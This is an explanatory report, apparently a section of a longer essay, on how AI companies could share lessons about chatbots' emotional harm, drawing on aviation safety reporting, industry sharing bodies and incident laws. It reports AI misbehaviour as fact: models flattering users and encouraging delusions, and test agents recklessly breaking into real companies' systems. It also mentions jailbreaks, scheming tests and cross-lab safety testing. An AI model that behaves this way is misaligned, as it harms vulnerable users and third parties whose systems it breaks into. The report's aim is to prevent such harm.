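| Facebook's slow changes to its ranking, 2019–2021 | Absent | Direct | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Indirect |
| Character.AI's few safeguards for teenagers, 2022–2024 | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Absent |
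| Replika's removal of erotic role-play, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Indirect |
| OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025 | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Indirect |
| OpenAI's delay in adding break reminders, 2025 | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Direct |
| OpenAI's abrupt removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Absent | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
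| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Absent |

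## Which arrangements would help companies learn from each other?

A system for sharing lessons between companies can help when one company has noticed a harm that another isn't looking for. It can also give worried employees better evidence than a feeling that something is wrong. But it would not have made OpenAI or Meta listen to their own staff. OpenAI released a flattering model against its testers' advice, and Meta kept relying on engagement after its researchers had measured how many teenagers were losing sleep.

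Other industries have long shared safety lessons, and AI companies have begun to share some about cyberattacks and weapons, but these arrangements were not designed to cover emotional harm in private conversations. The best arrangement for that is probably for companies to send a one-page report to a neutral body whenever they withdraw a model or feature because it harmed users. The law would need to protect the company's analysis, and the report should come with a test that other companies can run on their own products.

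### How pilots report mistakes without losing their licences

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but not other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

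The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, as the pilots' association AOPA recounts. The FAA could fine pilots or suspend their licences, so the pilots' union insisted that somebody else receive the reports. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with the FAA's money. It works like this:

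1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in a flight tells NASA what went wrong, or nearly did.
2. Analysts read the report and may ring the reporter for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the people who can fix it.
3. NASA removes all identifying details, returns the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name, and destroys the original report, as the flying website Boldmethod explains.
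4. The anonymous account can go into a public database, where airlines and researchers can find it.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the pilot can use the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a penalty.

The protection covers only unintentional violations, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show the pilot is unqualified. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have filed the report within ten days.

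ASRS has collected over 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have improved too, so it is hard to say how much ASRS contributed. The failure of the 1975 programme is better evidence, but only for the claim that people will report mistakes when they trust the recipient and have something to gain.

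The reports have weaknesses as data. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that they give the reporter's subjective view. Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* tells pilots that the paperwork "might just save your bacon", so the database probably overrepresents mistakes that the FAA punishes. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports can mean more danger or just more willingness to report it.

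Chatbot figures have the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched one incident database for American cases linking chatbots to self-harm and found 8 from 2024 and 77 from 2025. The increase may reflect more harm, but newspapers had also started looking for such cases.

A chatbot version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) could take reports from testers, support workers and the people who review disturbing conversations. However, ASRS's leniency and anonymity would be hard to copy. The FAA can promise leniency because it imposes the penalties, but AI companies also fear lawsuits from users' families, which no regulator can waive. Anonymity would also protect less, because removing identifying details, as NASA does, could hide which employee wrote a report but often not which company it was about. A report about an unnamed airline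 could concern any of dozens, whereas many readers would recognise the company whose assistant praised a business idea for a soggy cereal café in April 2025.

Users could also report harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that users, relatives and friends submitted through an online survey over about six months. The researchers found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. Nobody verified the accounts, and people who had come to no harm had no reason to answer. A neutral body could collect more reliable reports if it could ask the company, with the user's permission, for the conversation and the model version.

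Airlines also run internal programmes with similar protections, and the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators. A chatbot company could set one up without waiting for a new law or for its rivals. If OpenAI had had such a programme, Allan Brooks's three messages to the company about his delusions might have reached someone responsible for reading them.

### What companies already exchange

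American banks have shared warnings about cyberattacks through a common centre since 1999, and many other industries have similar centres. A bank that finds a malicious server sends the server's address to the centre, which can pass it on without naming the bank, and the other members block the server. Each member takes part because the same criminals may attack it next. Nobody can count the attacks this prevents, but the warnings take little effort to use. A 2015 federal law protected companies that shared such data from lawsuits and antitrust claims, though it lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

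The Tech Coalition, an industry group with 60 member companies, runs a similar programme called Lantern against the sexual exploitation of children. It is unrelated to the invented companion app of the same name. When a company finds an account that is grooming children, it can share a "signal", such as a username or web address. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, other companies investigate the signal on their own services and decide for themselves what to do.

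The Tech Coalition reports that from 2023 to 2025, companies shared 2,047,982 signals and took 353,806 actions against accounts, web addresses and pieces of content. That is about one action for every six signals, so the signals are evidently of some use. But the figures need checking, because the three-year total includes 26,119 pieces of content, fewer than the 27,646 that the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* gives for 2025 alone.

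Banks and child safety teams try to stop outsiders who move between services. Emotional harm usually comes from the product itself, so there may be no account to block. The nearest equivalent to a Lantern signal would be the name of a vulnerable user, and a company could use a shared list of lonely or suicidal people to exploit them.

Lantern's safeguards are more useful as a model. Participants agree not to accept signals directly from governments and to disclose within 14 days any government attempt to get access, according to a human rights assessment by BSR, a consultancy. BSR also warns that companies may share more than intended because terms such as "grooming" have no universally accepted definition. "Emotional reliance" is even vaguer, so a programme covering it would need to share facts about products and leave out users' identities.

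The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a channel for this. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its flattering update. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information that members may share:

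- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The list doesn't include emotional harm. One category covers weaknesses that affect a model's "intended functionality". Its examples all involve attacks, though a generous reading might include a model's tendency to flatter users. Companion app companies aren't members of the Forum, which plans to extend sharing to "other frontier AI companies" first.

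The Frontier Model Forum wrote that sharing information had led to concrete safety improvements. Its earlier update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and guidance on risky biology questions. The update gives no example of a company that changed or delayed a release, and the full information-sharing agreement isn't public.

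The Forum recommends a narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report to governments, and wants companies to share near misses and milder problems voluntarily. Its members would benefit from narrow duties, but the argument is reasonable, since too many trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to find. However, this arrangement leaves a gap for emotional harm. An update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, for example, is too mild for mandatory reporting and outside the subjects that voluntary sharing covers.

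The Forum could close this gap by adding a fourth category for harm to users' mental health, and by letting the companies behind Replika, Chai and similar apps join that part of the agreement. Members may already use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. A company warned about chatbots that plead with users not to leave would therefore break the agreement if it used the warning to make its own chatbot's pleas more effective.

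### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Both relaxed some outer safeguards to make the tests possible. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and scheming. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and its tests covered sycophancy.

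Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI showed "concerning forms of sycophancy" and sometimes endorsed a simulated user's harmful decisions, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic excluded o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, from this finding. In its report, Anthropic described models that at first urged an apparently delusional user to seek help but began to encourage the delusion a few messages later. Allan Brooks had a similar experience with ChatGPT in May 2025.

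This is one of the few documented cases of a sycophancy finding passing directly from one lab to another, but it is less clear that the finding changed anything. OpenAI replied that reducing sycophancy was already "a major effort" and that GPT-5, which it had released three weeks earlier, was much better. But it said that Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as conversations about spirituality, were valuable because OpenAI didn't prioritise those subjects. A rival's test may therefore be more useful than its results, because a company can rerun the test on its next model.

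The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two labs had nearly agreed to repeat the exercise. Ehsan (2026), in an article for investors, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that they abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. A tester could use the answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper copy of it, and a company that released a model after a rival's written warning could face enormous liability, as Elon Musk has argued.

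Liability is a weaker argument against sharing warnings than it seems, because a company that tests its models already creates records that a plaintiff's lawyer could ask for. OpenAI's testers, for example, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the flattering model. A rival's warning would make such a record more damaging.

In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies also want to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. It is unknown whether the body will deal with emotional harm.

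Companies can share tests without any contract. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might provoke it, and measures how often and how severely it occurs. The paper reported results for 16 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy towards delusional users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used reported cases of psychological harm to build simulated conversations. A small companion app company could run such tests without seeing any real user's messages. But simulated users may behave differently from real ones, and a company that trains its chatbot on a public test can pass it without making the chatbot safer.

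### What happened after the 2026 break-ins

The labs shared more after a different kind of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that, after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic later built a test partly inspired by the Hugging Face attack and ran it on its newer models.

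Within weeks of one company admitting a failure, a competitor had looked for the same problem, found it and begun to turn it into a test. No competitor is publicly known to have done the same after OpenAI withdrew an update that made its chatbot flatter users. Break-ins are easier to search for than flattery, because a company can check its logs for contact with an outside computer. Their victims are also companies with lawyers, whereas a user who has lost touch with reality may be grateful to the chatbot instead of complaining.

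Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents turned out to be wrong. In July it wrote that they were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September, after a deeper analysis, it concluded that Claude had ignored evidence that the targets were real and had behaved recklessly. A rival that acted only on the July account would have checked its network settings but not changed its models. A good reporting system should therefore collect the basic facts quickly and the cause later, and allow for corrections.

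Outside investigators also helped. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full transcripts and invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data.

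But OpenAI chose the questions and dates, excluded its planned fixes, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its drafting. That honesty helps readers see what pressure affected the report.

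Anthropic then signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks for its inquiry, with a possible extension, and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement helped before the inquiry began, because Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, in some that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

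Such goodwill may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to look for the causes in training and check whether a company's planned fixes would work, which the inquiry at OpenAI could not do.

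An inquiry into emotional harm would have to protect users' privacy as well as trade secrets. METR read transcripts from tests, but transcripts from a sycophantic update would contain details of real people's marriages, illnesses and delusions. Investigators could do much of the work without these transcripts by comparing the rate of distress signals in both halves of an A/B test and replaying invented conversations on the old and new models. They could read only the chats of people who had agreed to it.

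### What the law requires

Voluntary systems attract the willing, so several governments have made some reports compulsory. The main laws differ in who must report and in how bad things have to get first:

| Law | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Emotional harm | Small companion apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year, from July 2027 | Suicidal thoughts only | Covered |
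| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, within 15 days | Practically excluded | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | A critical safety incident, within 72 hours, from 2027 | Probably excluded | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Probably excluded | Not covered |
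| EU AI Act | Makers of the most powerful models, to the EU's AI Office; makers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | A serious incident | Death or serious harm to health | Mostly not covered |

SB 243 is the most relevant law here. It requires operators to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. It also lets injured users sue. Operators must report each year how many times their chatbot referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols, without including any personal information. The state will publish data from these reports, which rivals can then read.

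Companies may not learn much from the number of referrals, which is the main figure in the report. If one app reports 10,000 referrals and another 1,000, the first may have more users, more users in crisis or a chatbot that makes referrals more readily. The count might also include needless referrals, like the ones ChatGPT gave testers who asked about ADHD. Other companies would learn more if the report also gave the number of users and, for a random sample of conversations, how often the chatbot missed a crisis. The law also doesn't require companies to report on dependence, sleep or delusions.

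California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the law would probably not require the company to report them. New York's law follows California's closely, so the same is probably true there.

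These laws also miss most companion apps because the companies are too small. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Character.AI was taking in only about $64 million a year. When an app rents its model from a frontier lab, the lab has the duty to report harm that only the app company may see. OpenAI learned about Replika's users only because its own staff looked into it.

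On paper, the EU has the broadest definition of a serious incident. It includes death or serious harm to someone's health, and the EU's code of practice for the most powerful models explicitly mentions mental health. But the AI system must have led to the harm, directly or indirectly, and companies usually dispute that it did. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, so it could argue that there was no incident to report. A better trigger for reporting would be something the company can't dispute, such as its own decision to withdraw a model.

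Audits could check whether companies report honestly. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits will focus on the developers' own safety frameworks, which mostly concern catastrophic risks. A study described by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, found little independent testing or auditing of digital services and patchy protection for children who use chatbots. An auditor of a companion app could begin by asking whether anyone has ever looked at how the heaviest 1% of users are doing.

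Outside researchers could also investigate if they had the data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but lawmakers wrote it with social networks in mind rather than private chats with a companion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had to rely on OpenAI's own estimate of how many users are unusually attached to ChatGPT, and described the evidence on mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies.

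Companies can publish aggregate figures without exposing anyone. Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations it studied in which people sought personal guidance (Willison, 2026), and broke the figure down by topic. If several companies used the same definition of sycophancy, readers could compare their rates.

Whistleblower protection has the same gap as incident reporting. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover a tester who thinks a model makes lonely people dependent. California's general labour law protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities. Because SB 243 requires a suicide protocol, that protection should cover a support worker at a companion app who reports that the company ignores its protocol. The same worker would have much less protection for reporting that the app's character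 begs users to stay, because that may be legal.

### Five objections

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. It rules out routine sharing of transcripts, but companies can usually learn from an incident without them. For example, another company can check its own training for sycophancy without knowing who Allan Brooks is. In the few cases where the details matter, sharing them should require the user's consent. Removing names isn't enough, since the content of a million-word conversation can identify someone.

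Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or jointly holding back products. If five companion app companies agreed to drop a feature, customers could complain of collusion. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing findings through a neutral body and deciding separately how to act on them. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements already meet antitrust rules. Ehsan worries that two dominant labs that certify each other might keep smaller competitors out, which is a reason to publish the tests.

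Fear of lawsuits would stop companies from writing many reports, and American hospitals have a possible solution. Since 2005 they have been able to send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and federal law generally keeps those analyses out of court, though the patient's medical record stays available. A similar law for chatbots would protect a company's account of why a model went wrong, while a family that sued could still obtain the chats, the safety flags and the test results. Companies might try to hide embarrassing documents by calling them safety analysis, as patients have accused hospitals of doing, so courts would need the power to check.

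Compulsory reports can also become a formality, since a company can describe its protocol every year without learning whether it works. It is harder to fake an answer to a question that requires someone to review actual conversations, such as how often the chatbot failed to recognise a crisis in a random sample of 500.

Finally, a warning can help a less scrupulous company copy the harmful practice. Such a company might try flattery after reading that users came back more often with a flattering model. Leaving that finding out would make the report much less useful, though, because a careful company needs to know that its own A/B test will favour the bad model. The report can include the rise in return visits without giving its size or the exact reward settings. The added risk is fairly small anyway, since Chai and Meta have published much better instructions for bringing users back.

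### A one-page report on the April 2025 update

OpenAI's postmortem on the flattering update was long, and it left out the rise in return visits and the flattery of the restored version. A shorter report that included both, drawn from what is now public, could look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and dates | ChatGPT, update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. |
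| What went wrong | The model praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. |
| Who is most at risk | People with delusional beliefs or in a mental health crisis, especially in very long conversations. |
| What had changed | OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Together, these weakened the reward that had limited flattery. |
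| What looked good | In A/B tests, users preferred the new model and came back more often. |
| Who had doubts | Staff who chatted with the model felt that something was off. They had no test score to support them. |
| What nobody tested | Sycophancy, and signs of distress among users in the A/B test. |
| What OpenAI did | It told the model to flatter less, then restored the previous version. |
| What is still wrong | The previous version also flatters users too much. OpenAI kept it for its skill at mathematics, science and coding. |
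| What is unknown | How many people came to harm, and how much each change contributed. |
| What others should check | Whether votes or return visits affect any reward. Whether the new model praises a user's bad plan more than the old one does, with memory switched on. Whether distress has risen among the heaviest users. Whether testers can stop a launch. |
| Permitted use | Safety testing, safeguards and research. |

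OpenAI probably knew most of this within days, and the entry on harm could have followed in a second version.

OpenAI's own support team might have been the first to benefit. Brooks began his long conversation in May, after the withdrawal. A support worker who had read the entries on who was at risk and what was still wrong would have had good reason to pass on his complaint instead of answering with advice on settings.

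Meta could have used the report for its general assistant, which one of its teams trained directly on users' heart reactions. Another Meta team had already seen that thumbs-up votes reward flattery, so the company would have learned from the report that a rival had found the same problem on a much larger scale. Chai left conversations of more than 100 messages out of its main measure, and following the advice to check the heaviest users would have led it to examine them. Replika and Character.AI could have run the bad-plan test in an afternoon.

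The report might also have helped OpenAI in 2026, when ChatGPT asked a supposed teenager who was hearing voices to choose between two answers. A team that had read the report might have thought to stop collecting votes from people in crisis. The report would have made the least difference to OpenAI's decision to keep the previous version, because the people who decided already knew what was wrong with it.
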